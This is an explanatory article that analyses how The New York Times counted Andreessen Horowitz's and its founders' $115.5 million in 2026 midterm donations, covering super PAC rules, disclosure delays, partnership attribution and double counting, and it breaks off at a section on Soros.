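# The New York Times count of Andreessen Horowitz's $115.5 million in 2026 midterm donations

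## What did The New York Times report in May 2026?

In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given more than $115.5 million to influence that year's US midterm elections. Most of the money went to committees that back candidates friendly to cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence. No other known donor had given as much by then. George Soros, the investor who has long funded Democrats, was second at $102.9 million, followed by Elon Musk at $85 million and the billionaire trader Jeff Yass at $81.8 million, according to figures Latin Times took from the article.

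The article ran under the title *Andreessen Horowitz Is Spending on Politics Like No Other*. The Times began its summary line with "you haven't seen anything yet," which Andreessen said in 2000 to people who thought politics already had a lot of money in it. It then called the firm "the biggest known spender on this campaign cycle." That phrase still appears in Feedbagel's *Andreessen Horowitz Becomes Top Political Spender in Midterm Cycle with $115.5 Million*. Another passage, which a reader posted to the link forum NHacker Next, describes how close Andreessen had come to the Trump administration. By his own account, he spent half his time during the transition at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, and two former partners of the firm took senior government jobs.

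Some retellings simplified the claim. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* credits the whole $115.5 million to the firm, but the sum combines donations from the firm and both founders. The ranking was also as of May. Semafor, writing the same day, called the firm the largest donor "so far," and Cameron (2026) reported in *The billionaires who spent, won and lost the most at the midterms* that Musk had given far more than anyone else by the November election.

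### The firm

Andreessen and Horowitz founded the firm in 2009. Its usual short name, a16z, is made up of the first and last letters of "Andreessen Horowitz" and the number of letters between them. A venture capital firm collects money from outside investors such as pension funds and university endowments, buys stakes in young companies, and hopes that a few grow enough to cover the losses on the many that fail. Andreessen was already well known for co-creating Mosaic, the early web browser that helped popularize the internet, and co-founding the browser company Netscape. In a 2011 essay, *Why Software Is Eating the World*, he argued that software companies were about to take over large parts of the economy, and the firm has invested on that theory ever since. The firm now manages more than $100 billion.

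The firm's best-known investments include Meta, Lyft and Airbnb, but its crypto and AI investments are more relevant here. Americans for Financial Reform, a coalition that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, lists OpenAI among the firm's holdings, along with the crypto companies Coinbase, Ripple and Uniswap. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm, counts more than 142 AI companies in the firm's portfolio and says that about 40 percent of its new capital in 2026 is going into AI. One of those companies is xAI, whose founder, Musk, is among the donors the firm outranked.

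This wasn't the firm's first election. It had made political donations before, but Engadget, following the Times, dates the steep increase to 2024.

### Why a donor can give this much

Federal law caps what a person may give directly to a candidate. The limit for the 2026 elections was $3,500 per election, as Cameron notes. The primary and the November vote count separately, so a candidate who runs in both can take $7,000 from one person. A donor who gave that much to one candidate in each of the year's 435 House races and 35 Senate races would give about $3.3 million, a small fraction of the May count. Party committees may accept larger donations, which are also capped.

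A political action committee, or PAC, raises and spends money to influence elections. An ordinary PAC may accept no more than $5,000 a year from any one person. A super PAC can accept donations of any size and spend as much as it likes, provided it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its spending with them. Money that a group spends on those terms to support or oppose a candidate, such as on television ads, is called an independent expenditure.

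Super PACs exist because of two court rulings in 2010, though the reasoning behind them is older. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress may limit contributions to campaigns, because a large gift can buy a favor or appear to, but may not limit what people spend independently to argue for or against a candidate. In January 2010, in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*, the Court extended the protection for independent spending to corporations and unions. Five of the nine justices held that such spending does not corrupt, whoever pays for it.

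Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, a federal appeals court held that the government has no good reason to cap individuals' gifts to groups that only spend independently. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to such a group. That July the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which federal political committees report their money, accepted that the same reasoning applies to corporations and unions. Companies can therefore appear alongside billionaires on a list of top donors.

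The argument depends on the idea that independence removes the danger of corruption, which many people doubt. A candidate can presumably be as grateful for a $10 million ad campaign as for a check, and can usually find out easily who paid. Defenders of the rulings reply that the money buys political speech, and that politicians who could cap speech about elections would be tempted to do so to protect their own seats. Michael Kang, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Cameron that the 2026 midterms showed "the collapse of campaign finance law."

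Cameron cites a finding by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks political money, that 1 percent of donors accounted for 98 percent of donations to outside groups in the 2026 cycle, meaning groups other than the parties and the candidates' own campaigns. CBS News reported that ultra-wealthy donors gave more than $3 billion in the 2024 elections. In *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors*, Brunet (2026) studied the top 40 midterm donors since *Citizens United* and found that crypto had surged, organized labor had dropped out, Republicans drew more of the support than before, and less of the money was transparent.

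### What becomes public, and when

Super PACs can accept donations of any size, but they must file regular reports with the FEC naming everyone who has given them more than $200 in total over the year, with the date and size of each gift. For individuals, the reports also list an employer and occupation. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure rules by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*. Anyone can look up these entries, and newspapers and trackers use them to calculate their totals. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, for example, lists Horowitz's occupation as "cofounder and GP" (general partner). The entries depend on what the committees file, and Transformer warns that filers occasionally list the wrong employer.

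The reports come with a delay that depends partly on whether a super PAC chooses to file monthly or quarterly. BNN Bloomberg (2024) noted during the last presidential race that the super PACs linked to both parties' Senate leaders filed quarterly. Quarterly filers report only twice in an odd-numbered year, so a gift from early January 2025 could go undisclosed until the end of July.

The founders' own gifts show the lag. In mid-April, Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the two men had put $25 million into Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports pro-AI candidates. The report drew on a filing released on April 15, the deadline for reports on the first three months of the year, so the public learned of the checks at least two weeks, and possibly more than three months, after the founders wrote them. The Times faced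 the same lag when it added up the donations in May. The most recent gifts in the paragraphs that Common Dreams quotes from the Times article date from March.

The delay matters most at the end of a campaign. According to Cameron, the last reports before the November vote covered donations only through October 14, so voters could not look up later donors until after the election. According to a CNBC analysis that Cameron cites, 22 super PACs formed in the final ten weeks of the race and spent about $637 million.

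Political groups' spending becomes public much faster than the donations that fund it. Once a group's independent expenditures in a race reach $10,000, it must report them within 48 hours. In the last weeks before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. Voters can therefore learn within days that a super PAC has bought ads against a candidate, but may have to wait months to learn who funded them.

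### Giving and spending

The firm and its founders were, strictly speaking, donors, although the Times called a16z a "spender." They gave money to committees, which decided what ads to buy and when. Total donations and total spending can differ a lot at any given moment, because a committee may hold a gift for a year or more. Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC and one of the firm's largest recipients, had more than $193 million in the bank with its affiliates (sister super PACs that work with it and often handle races in one party) in January 2026, according to an Axios report that Latin Times cites. Donors had already given that money, but it had not yet been spent on the midterms.

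Mixing up the two also makes it easy to count the same dollar twice. Suppose a firm gives $10 million to a super PAC, which passes the money to an affiliate, which buys $10 million of ads. The filings will show a $10 million gift, a $10 million transfer and a $10 million independent expenditure, and anyone who adds them up will get $30 million. In *Tech Influence Watch*, a tracker of crypto and AI money in the 2026 elections, White publishes separate figures for what donors give, what PACs raise and what reaches the races, and warns readers not to add them together. Her figures for what PACs raise include transfers from other committees and cash left over from earlier elections. The $115.5 million in the May article measures what donors gave, not how much had reached a race by May.

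### Why "known"

The word "known" in "biggest known spender" matters because the count covers only gifts to federal committees that the filings attribute to a named donor. It excludes money for state races, which falls under state disclosure rules, and money in federal races whose donors are not publicly named.

That last kind is dark money, which is election spending by groups, mostly nonprofits, that do not disclose their donors. Federal tax law lets certain nonprofits take part in politics as long as politics is not their main purpose, and they generally don't have to tell the public who funds them. Such a group can buy ads itself or give to a super PAC. If a billionaire gives $20 million to a nonprofit that later gives $20 million to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as its donor, and rankings built from FEC filings don't add the money to the billionaire's total.

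A month before its article on Andreessen Horowitz, The New York Times reported a "remarkable shift" in who pays for American politics, writing that the donors "often aren't people at all." Political Wire's *Wealthy Donors Are Hiding Political Money* (2026) quotes the report, which said the ten largest single donations of the midterms to that point totaled almost $300 million. In August, the Times included dark-money groups in its list of the 20 biggest donors, in an article republished as RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026). Those groups have their own donors, and some may well be people who also appear on the list under their own names.

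So Andreessen Horowitz led among the donors whose giving the public could see. The filings can't rule out that another donor gave more through nonprofits, or that the firm or its founders also gave that way and exceeded $115.5 million. A hidden gift wouldn't have to be enormous to change the order at the top. The firm and its founders led Soros by $12.6 million, less than half the average size of the ten donations in the April report, which was nearly $30 million.

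## Which committees received the money?

More than four-fifths of the $115.5 million went to two super PACs, Fairshake for crypto and Leading the Future for AI. Engadget's summary of the Times article lists $47.5 million to Fairshake, $12 million to President Donald Trump's super PAC MAGA Inc., and $900,000 from Andreessen to the Republican National Committee (RNC). It gives no sum for Leading the Future, but that committee's filings show $50 million. These four amounts total $110.4 million. The remaining $5.1 million or so seems to have gone out in much smaller gifts, mostly to party committees and members of Congress.

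The table breaks the total into instalments. Many of the dates come from Follow the Crypto and a database on the site Citation Needed, two trackers that White built from FEC data. Entries marked "probably" or "perhaps" are inferences, which are explained below.

| Recipient | Amount | Giver | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake | about $23.5 million | the firm | November 2024 |
| Fairshake | $24 million | the firm | December 10, 2025 |
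| Leading the Future | $25 million | the firm, with half attributed to each founder | August 22, 2025 |
| Leading the Future | $25 million | the firm, with half attributed to each founder | February 11, 2026 |
| MAGA Inc. | $3 million | Andreessen | February 3 and March 31, 2025 |
| MAGA Inc. | $6 million | probably the firm | probably March 2026 |
| MAGA Inc. | about $3 million | perhaps Horowitz | not traced |
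| Republican National Committee | $443,000 | Andreessen | March 13, 2026 |
| Republican National Committee | about $457,000 | Andreessen | not traced |
| Other party committees, super PACs and candidates | about $5.1 million | the firm and both founders | mostly 2025 and early 2026 |
| Total | over $115.5 million | | |

### Fairshake

Crypto companies and investors set up Fairshake in 2023 to elect members of Congress who would write friendlier rules for their industry. Latin Times quotes Fairshake as saying it supports candidates who want the United States to be "the home to innovators building the next generation of the internet." Its most visible representative is Josh Vlasto, a spokesman and media strategist. According to Fortune (2025), Vlasto previously worked for two New York Democrats, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and former governor Andrew Cuomo.

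The firm made its first gift toward the 2026 midterms around the time of the 2024 election. On November 4, 2024, the day before the presidential vote, Bloomberg's *VC Firm A16z Pledges $23 Million to Fairshake for 2026 Midterms* (2024) reported that the firm had promised more than $23 million to Fairshake and its affiliates. Coinlive, citing the Times, dates the payment to November 6, the day after the vote. The payment was probably about $23.5 million, the amount left after subtracting the firm's later gift from the $47.5 million. Counts that start the election cycle after that date exclude this payment.

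The later gift was $24 million. Moore (2026), in *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Set up to Smash Super PAC Spending Records*, found that most of what Fairshake raised in the second half of 2025 arrived in December. Congress was then debating Fairshake's stated top priority, the CLARITY Act, a bill on how regulators should treat crypto markets. The firm and almost everyone else then stopped giving to Fairshake, at least for a while. Fairshake's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) lists $380 in contributions and $2.7 million in bank interest for the first five months of 2026. All of the $47.5 million therefore arrived before 2026.

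The crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple have each given Fairshake more than a16z has in the current cycle. White reported in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend on the midterms* (2026) that Coinbase had given $56 million, Ripple $48 million and a16z $24 million, though the a16z figure evidently leaves out the firm's November 2024 gift. Together, the three supplied $128 million of the $129 million in new money that Fairshake had raised by then. The Block's *Crypto PAC Fairshake raises $116 million for 2026 midterms* (2025) also names Uniswap Labs and Jump Crypto, the crypto arm of a trading firm, among the backers. Jump Crypto gave $10 million. a16z has a financial stake in Coinbase, Ripple and Uniswap.

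Fairshake has two affiliates, Protect Progress for Democratic candidates and Defend American Jobs for Republicans. Donors mostly give to Fairshake, which passes money on as races come up. It moved $50 million to its affiliates between January and May 2026 and still had $125.8 million in the bank at the end of May, a few weeks after the Times article. That balance presumably included a good part of what the firm had given.

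### Leading the Future

Leading the Future is newer and depends far more on the firm. a16z helped found it with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and it began reporting its finances in August 2025. Fortune reported at the time that the group hoped to repeat what Fairshake had done for crypto. Vlasto, a strategist for Fairshake, also runs Leading the Future with Zac Moffatt, a former digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign who heads the conservative consulting firm Targeted Victory.

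The group says it will support candidates of either party who want a "national regulatory framework for AI." NOTUS (2026) calls that phrase an industry euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws, a policy known as federal preemption. But Moffatt and Vlasto said in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* that a national framework would create American jobs and protect users, families and communities.

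News reports disagree about who gave the firm's share. Bloomberg Government credited the 2026 gift to the two founders, while Axios credited it to a16z and the founders together. NOTUS wrote that each founder had "personally" given $12.5 million in 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) also credited each founder with that sum.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter lists a single $25 million contribution, dated February 11, from A16Z Capital Management, LLC, at an address on Sand Hill Road in Menlo Park. Two more lines, labeled "partnership attribution," show $12.5 million for each founder. These amounts are part of the $25 million, because the committee reports $25 million in contributions for the quarter and would have reported $50 million if the founders had given separately.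 The committee's filing for 2025 has the same three lines for a gift on August 22.

The extra lines appear because the FEC counts a partnership's gift as coming from both the business and its partners, and it treats a limited liability company taxed as a partnership the same way. The gift can be described as $50 million from the firm or as $25 million from each founder, but both descriptions refer to the same money. Someone who searched the filings for all three names and added the results would get $100 million, twice the real figure. The Times combined the firm and its founders in one total, so whose name the money was under didn't affect its count.

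The February date also shows how long this gift stayed out of public view: exactly nine weeks.

From its launch through March 2026, Leading the Future reported $75.1 million in contributions, two-thirds of it from a16z. Nearly all the rest came from Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave $12.5 million each on September 12, 2025. The only other contribution was $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. In the first quarter of 2026, a16z was the sole contributor. Fairshake depends much less on a16z, because Coinbase and Ripple could keep a large operation going without it.

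Like Fairshake, Leading the Future works through two affiliated super PACs, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It gave each $5 million in December 2025 and another $5 million in early 2026. Some investors gave to the affiliates directly. Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and Joe Lonsdale's company gave $250,000 to American Mission. Leading the Future also gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state races.

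The group's announced totals are much larger than those in its filings. By April 2026, it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. That figure includes funds raised by dark-money nonprofits, and Moore noted in February that the group was advertising far more in pledges than it had in cash. The super PAC did report receiving the $50 million from a16z.

### MAGA Inc. and the Republican National Committee

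Make America Great Again Inc. (MAGA Inc.) is the main super PAC supporting Trump. Trump allies set it up in 2022 under Taylor Budowich, a former Trump spokesman who later joined the White House staff. It has kept raising money even though the Constitution bars Trump from winning another term. A spokesperson told KRDO (2026) that it would "help candidates who support President Trump's America First agenda," and listed border security and the cost of living among its concerns. The statement included no policy on crypto or AI. That may be part of the super PAC's appeal to companies in those industries, which can give to it without having to agree with one another about anything beyond supporting the president.

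MAGA Inc. raised $305 million between the 2024 election and early 2026, almost entirely in gifts of $1 million or more, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). The committee's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows that it had $347.8 million in the bank at the end of March 2026. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders supplied 3 or 4 percent of what the committee had raised by then.

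Several of MAGA Inc.'s other large donors also come from technology and crypto. The super PAC received $176.9 million in the first half of 2025, according to its *FEC Form 3X* (2025). NOTUS reported that the largest single gift in that period was $15 million from Yass and that Musk gave $5 million. In the second half, Brockman gave $25 million and the operator of the exchange Crypto.com gave $20 million, according to Singh's *Trump-aligned MAGA Inc. super PAC enters 2026 with $300 million stockpile* (2026). NOTUS counts the Brockman gift as the couple's in *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*, and reports that they gave the same amount to Leading the Future. Brockman and a16z thus provided most of that AI committee's money, and both also gave to the president's super PAC.

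The $12 million from a16z is harder to trace than the gifts to the industry committees. Citation Needed lists two payments from Andreessen, $500,000 on February 3, 2025 and $2.5 million on March 31. NOTUS also reported that he gave $3 million in that period.

Andreessen Horowitz probably gave another $6 million to MAGA Inc. in March 2026. Follow the Crypto's page on the firm had no entry for MAGA Inc. on April 5. MAGA Inc. filed its March report on April 20, and by the next day the page listed a $6 million donation. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* also lists $6 million from tech and AI corporations to MAGA Inc. It evidently counts Andreessen Horowitz among those corporations, because its $50.1 million total for their gifts to Leading the Future equals the combined gifts of Andreessen Horowitz and Perplexity.

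That leaves $3 million unaccounted for. A gift from Horowitz equal to Andreessen's would account for it. Follow the Crypto's page on the firm doesn't list one, but it doesn't list Andreessen's $3 million either, so the omission is only weak evidence against a Horowitz gift.

The RNC gift has a similar gap. Citation Needed lists four payments from Andreessen on March 13, 2026, three of $132,900 and one of $44,300, totaling $443,000. Those amounts are the legal limits for 2026, when one person could give a national party committee $44,300 for general purposes and $132,900 for each of three special accounts, which pay for conventions, party headquarters and legal costs. The limits apply per year, so a donor who gave the maximum in both 2025 and 2026 would have given $886,000. That is close to the reported $900,000, which suggests that the Times found a set of 2025 payments that the tracker lacks,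 though I'd need to see the entries to be sure.

### The remaining $5 million

Follow the Crypto's April 21 page on the firm lists more than a hundred smaller recipients. They received roughly $5 million in total, about the missing amount, excluding donations to the RNC and a $250,000 gift from another partner, Alex Rampell, to a pro-Israel super PAC.

The largest is SLF PAC, a super PAC for Senate Republicans, which received $1.75 million, including $750,000 from Andreessen on March 19, 2026. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee received $479,534 and its Democratic counterpart received $188,600. About $300,000 went to Grow the Majority, a joint fund led by House Speaker Mike Johnson, and the firm gave $150,000 to the Congressional Leadership Fund, which supports House Republicans.

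Dozens of smaller gifts went to members of Congress and their personal PACs. Andreessen and Horowitz often each gave a candidate the legal maximum of $7,000. Many recipients have a direct say over the firm's industries. French Hill, a Republican from Arkansas, chairs the House committee that oversees financial services, and Tom Emmer, the Republican whip, has long championed crypto. The Democrats on the list include Ritchie Torres of New York and two members of the House leadership, Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar.

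The gifts on the tracker's page don't exactly match the missing $5 million. They include gifts from other partners, whom the Times left out, especially Chris Dixon, who often gave to the same candidates within a day or two of the founders. Most of the $5 million very likely went to these recipients, but the available records don't account for all of it.

The two copies of the page show that much of the money had become public only recently. Between April 5 and April 21, the entry for Leading the Future rose by $25 million, the one for MAGA Inc. by $6 million and the one for SLF PAC by $1.5 million. These increases add up to $32.5 million, more than a quarter of the total that the Times published in May.

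### How much of it was party money?

Leading the Future received 43 percent of the May count and Fairshake 41 percent. MAGA Inc. and the RNC together received 11 percent. Adding the other Republican committees and super PACs named above brings the Republican share to about 14 percent. The remaining 2 percent or so went mainly to candidates of both parties and to the Democrats' Senate committee.

The crypto and AI super PACs each choose candidates by their positions on one subject and have an affiliate for each party, so their money does not belong in either party's column. Fairshake, the crypto group, has also spent heavily against Republicans. White reports that its network put more than $10 million behind the Democrat Elissa Slotkin in Michigan's 2024 Senate race, where she beat the Republican Mike Rogers.

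Some of the industry's Republicans resented this enough to give to other committees instead. The twins Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the crypto exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024. By early 2026 they had given it nothing for the midterms and had put more than $21 million into the Digital Freedom Fund, a new super PAC that openly supports Trump's agenda. The exchange Kraken also switched. These donors would have had little reason to leave if Fairshake were just a Republican committee.

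White is more skeptical and calls Fairshake's stance a "veneer of nonpartisanship." The criticism has some merit, because a super PAC can apply the same test to everyone and still help one party more if that party's candidates pass more often. The results can also matter well beyond crypto. In 2024, Fairshake helped defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and critic of the industry, whose seat was one of four that Republicans gained when they took control of the Senate.

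Leading the Future had a shorter record by May 2026. Its equal transfers to Think Big and American Mission support its claim to work with both parties, but equal budgets don't guarantee equal effects. The money for Florida also went through the Republican affiliate's state committee.

The firm was willing to fund friendly Democrats through the industry super PACs, but its donations to openly partisan groups show its own preference more clearly. Republican committees received at least $15 million, while the Democrats' Senate committee received less than $200,000. White found the same tilt across the crypto industry, where 92 percent of the money that companies and executives gave to candidates and partisan committees went to Republicans.

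## How was the total counted?

The May count is a sum of individual contributions listed in FEC filings. Adding them up requires deciding which names to search for, which entries repeat the same gift, and when the 2026 election cycle began. The starting date mattered most because the firm gave about $23.5 million right after the 2024 election. A count that began on January 1, 2025 would have put the firm and its founders at about $92 million, below the $102.9 million reported for Soros.

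### Finding the gifts

Andreessen Horowitz is a trading name, so a search of the raw filings has to use the firm's legal name. That name appears as AH Capital Management, L.L.C. in Fairshake's filings and in the lobbying registration of BGR Government Affairs, which has the firm as a client. But Leading the Future listed the firm's $25 million gift from February 2026 under A16Z Capital Management, LLC. A search for only AH Capital Management would miss that gift, and probably the $25 million from August 2025 as well. The founders' names are the surest link between the two companies, because both committees list Andreessen and Horowitz beneath the company's entry.

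The founders' personal gifts need separate searches, which work only if the committee spelled the donor's name correctly. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, a page on the 2024 elections, lists Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss under two spellings. They gave $50,000 each as "Winkelvoss" in December 2023 and $2.45 million each as "Winklevoss" a month later. A name like Andreessen presumably causes similar problems.

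The FEC publishes the entries in bulk, and a raw download can contain the same gift more than once. This happens because committees correct their reports by filing amended versions, which repeat entries from the original. Each copy carries the same transaction number, so the person counting can keep one and discard the rest. They also have to subtract refunds, which committees report separately from contributions. Otherwise the total would include money that donors got back.

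### One gift on three lines

Gifts from companies like a16z can cause a much larger error. Under the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*, a limited liability company (LLC) counts as a corporation if it files its taxes as one or has publicly traded shares. Otherwise it usually counts as a partnership, and its gifts also count as gifts from its partners.

The FEC gives the example of a firm that donates $1,000 to a candidate and has four partners, who take 30, 20, 25 and 25 percent of the profits. The full $1,000 counts against the firm's limit, and $300, $200, $250 and $250 count against the partners' own limits. Without that rule, partners who had already given the maximum could give again through the firm.

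Super PACs have no contribution limits, so the attribution rules matter only for their disclosures. LobbyComply Blog describes a case in which a super PAC listed only LLCs as the donors of two gifts. FEC commissioners, including Ellen Weintraub, responded that the rules "apply to all committees" and that the agency might seek penalties in future cases. The FEC's *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025) offers a form that committees can send to LLC donors to get the missing details.

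Fairshake's report for May 2024 includes an example of such a gift. It lists $25 million from AH Capital Management on May 30, with the note "See Attribution Below." The same page has entries of $12.5 million each for Andreessen and Horowitz, with AH Capital Management as their employer. The three entries add up to $50 million, but the page's subtotal is $25 million. The committee's total for the month, $85,008,745 in itemized contributions, also includes the gift only once.

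The firm had already made two gifts to Fairshake in that election cycle. Follow the Crypto lists the founders' shares of all three, which add up as follows:

| Date | The firm's gift | Andreessen's share | Horowitz's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 23, 2023 | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| December 13, 2023 | $14 million | $7 million | $7 million |
| May 30, 2024 | $25 million | $12.5 million | $12.5 million |
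| Total | $44 million | $22 million | $22 million |

Chapman and Allison (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, correctly described these gifts as $44 million from the firm, with $22 million attributed to each founder. Adding all three figures would count the money twice and give $88 million.

The FEC's data mark lines such as the founders' shares of the company's gifts with an X, which usually means that the amount isn't part of the committee's total. But deleting every marked line could also remove other kinds of gifts, such as those that a committee received and passed on as the donor directed, and the FEC's *Contributions by individuals file description* advises including the marked lines when using the bulk data. For a16z, the simplest solution is to count the company's line, ignore the founders' shares of it, and keep the gifts that the founders made on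 their own.

In the post *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC*, Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, a16z crypto, objects to reporting that lists the founders as additional donors. It says this "double counts" the money and treats the firm's gifts as personal ones, and that the extra lines naming the founders only show who owns the company.

The firm is right that the entries under the founders' names aren't additional money. It is less clear whether the gifts were personal. Under FEC rules, a partnership can attribute a gift to only some of its partners, but the money must then come out of those partners' profits. Filings that name only Andreessen and Horowitz therefore suggest that the two men bore the cost, even though the company made the payment.

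Totals for individuals can also lead to double counting in the current cycle. In early April 2026, Follow the Crypto credited Horowitz with $28.56 million and Andreessen with $28.48 million. Those sums are much larger than their known personal gifts and evidently include their shares of the firm's donations, so adding them to the firm's total would count most of the money twice.

The Times avoided double counting in May, since its total is only about $5 million more than the sum of the gifts to the four main recipients, with each gift counted once. If it had also added the founders' shares of the Leading the Future gifts and of the November 2024 Fairshake gift, the total would have exceeded $188 million.

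### The date and size of the November 2024 gift

The Times's autumn list of top donors covers gifts from November 5, 2024, the day of the presidential election, through October 14, 2026, according to *Megadonantes de las Midterms 2026* (2026), Periodismo Digital's Spanish-language account of the list. The Times evidently started counting before January 1, 2025, when the FEC's two-year period for the 2026 midterms began.

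The May article seems to have used the same starting date or one very close to it. Coinlive's summary mentions the firm's gift of November 6, 2024. The $47.5 million that Engadget lists for Fairshake must also include that gift, because the firm's only other known payment to Fairshake for the midterms was $24 million in December 2025.

Sources date the November gift to either November 4 or November 6, and a count that starts on November 5 would include it only under the later date. Bloomberg and CoinDesk (2024) reported it on November 4, but Bloomberg called it a pledge and CoinDesk included it in the firm's "commitments." LittleSis' *Fairshake*, which draws on FEC filings, dates the founders' most recent shares to November 6, when the money arrived. Committees report the day they receive a gift, so November 6 is the right date for a count.

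The filings also account for the amount. LittleSis credits each founder with $33.5 million to Fairshake through November 6, $11.5 million more than the $22 million from the three earlier gifts. Together, the two increases total $23 million. ProPublica's *Fairshake POST-GENERAL Filings* lists receipts of $23,000,313 for the reporting period that ended on November 25, so Fairshake took in almost nothing else in that period.

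The other $500,000 probably went to Fairshake's affiliates. ProPublica's *Defend American Jobs Post-General 2024 Report* (2024) lists $250,000 in contributions, and ProPublica's *Protect Progress POST-GENERAL Filings* lists receipts of the same amount. Neither summary names the donor, but adding the two amounts to the other $23 million gives exactly the $23.5 million needed to reach $47.5 million. The firm had supported the affiliates before. In May 2024, a16z crypto put its gifts to Fairshake and associated PACs at $47 million, $3 million more than Fairshake alone had received from the firm.

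### What a later starting date would change

Leaving out the November 2024 money lowers the total for the firm and its founders to $92 million. The other donors' totals could fall too, because any gifts they made in the last eight weeks of 2024 would be excluded.

| Donor | May count | Counting from January 1, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | over $115.5 million | about $92 million |
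| George Soros | $102.9 million | $102.9 million or less |
| Elon Musk | $85 million | $85 million or less |
| Jeff Yass | $81.8 million | $81.8 million or less |

If the count started at the beginning of 2025, Musk and Yass would stay behind the firm, since a later start can't add gifts to their totals. Soros would move into first place unless he gave more than about $10.9 million between the 2024 election and the end of that year.

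The published totals don't show when Soros gave, so the change at the top is likely but not certain. The weeks just after the Democrats lost the presidency would have been an odd time for a Democratic donor to give so much, though some donors do make large gifts then. Jump Crypto, for example, gave Fairshake $10 million on December 24, 2024, judging by the difference between LittleSis's total and the earlier gifts that Follow the Crypto lists.

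The starting date also affects how much the firm's giving seems to have grown. Coinlive compares the May total with about $63 million in the 2024 cycle, which implies an increase of 83 percent almost six months before the midterms. The $63 million can't include the November 2024 gift, because the firm's gifts to Fairshake alone would then come to $67 million. The FEC's dates put that gift in the 2024 cycle, which makes the totals about $86.5 million for 2024 and $92 million for 2026, an increase of 6 percent by May.

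### Which date is better?

The main argument for starting the count on January 1 is consistency. The FEC's period is the same for every donor, so researchers can reproduce one another's totals without judging what each gift was for. Americans for Financial Reform starts its count of crypto and AI groups' spending on that date, and ProPublica lists Fairshake's post-election report under the 2024 cycle.

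White's $24 million figure for a16z's gifts to Fairshake also leaves out the November payment. She accounts for that money separately, by reporting that Fairshake had $64 million left over from its 2024 fundraising. Her method makes sense for measuring what a committee has available, since the year a donation arrived makes little difference to that total, but it is less useful for measuring how much a donor has given toward the midterms.

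Starting the count early can also credit donations to the wrong election. Some gifts that arrive just after a vote help pay that campaign's remaining bills, but a count that begins on election day includes them in the next cycle.

That objection is weak for this gift, because the firm announced that the money was for 2026 and it arrived after the polls had closed. Fairshake also didn't seem to need it for old bills. It spent only about $508,000 during the period covered by its post-election report and had $54.3 million in the bank at the end.

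For candidates, the FEC applies the $200 reporting threshold over an election cycle rather than a calendar year. The cycle begins the day after the previous general election for the seat. The November date therefore seems the better choice for ranking midterm donors, though the firm's first place then depends on a single round of giving.

### The drop to $115.3 million

In August, the Times listed the 20 biggest donors and counted $115.3 million from the firm and its founders, about $200,000 less than in May. Such totals normally rise as new filings come in, so a lower figure means that a committee returned money or that the Times changed or corrected what it counted.

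Refunds from candidates probably explain only part of the drop. Campaigns generally have to return money given for the November election if the candidate loses the primary, and the founders gave to dozens of candidates. But each refund could be at most $3,500, so it would take 58 of them to reach $200,000. A single refund from a super PAC or a few from party committees could reach that amount.

A change in the Times's method is at least as plausible. According to Periodismo Digital, the autumn list leaves out personal loans and state committees that don't register with the FEC. It also combines business partners who gave together, married couples, and affiliated organizations. If the August list followed the same rules, the Times may have removed something it had included in May, and dropping one $250,000 gift would have been enough to explain the difference. But none of these rules clearly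 applies to a known a16z gift, so the reason remains uncertain.

The difference is less than 0.2 percent of the total, far too small to affect the firm's $12.6 million lead over Soros in May. The lack of growth is more informative because committees filed several more months of reports between the two articles. Unless the Times also removed some large older gifts, the firm and its founders added very little in that time.

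## How did the total compare with Soros, Musk and Yass?

In the May count, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given 12 percent more than George Soros, 36 percent more than Elon Musk and 41 percent more than Jeff Yass. The lead over Soros was about half of one of the firm's $25 million gifts to Leading the Future.

| Donor | May count | a16z's lead | Where most of the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
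| a16z and its founders | over $115.5 million | | crypto and AI super PACs |
| George Soros | $102.9 million | $12.6 million | his family's super PAC, which funds Democratic groups |
| Elon Musk | $85 million | $30.5 million | his own super PAC and other Republican committees |
| Jeff Yass | $81.8 million | $33.7 million | Republican, school-choice and Trump committees |

### Soros

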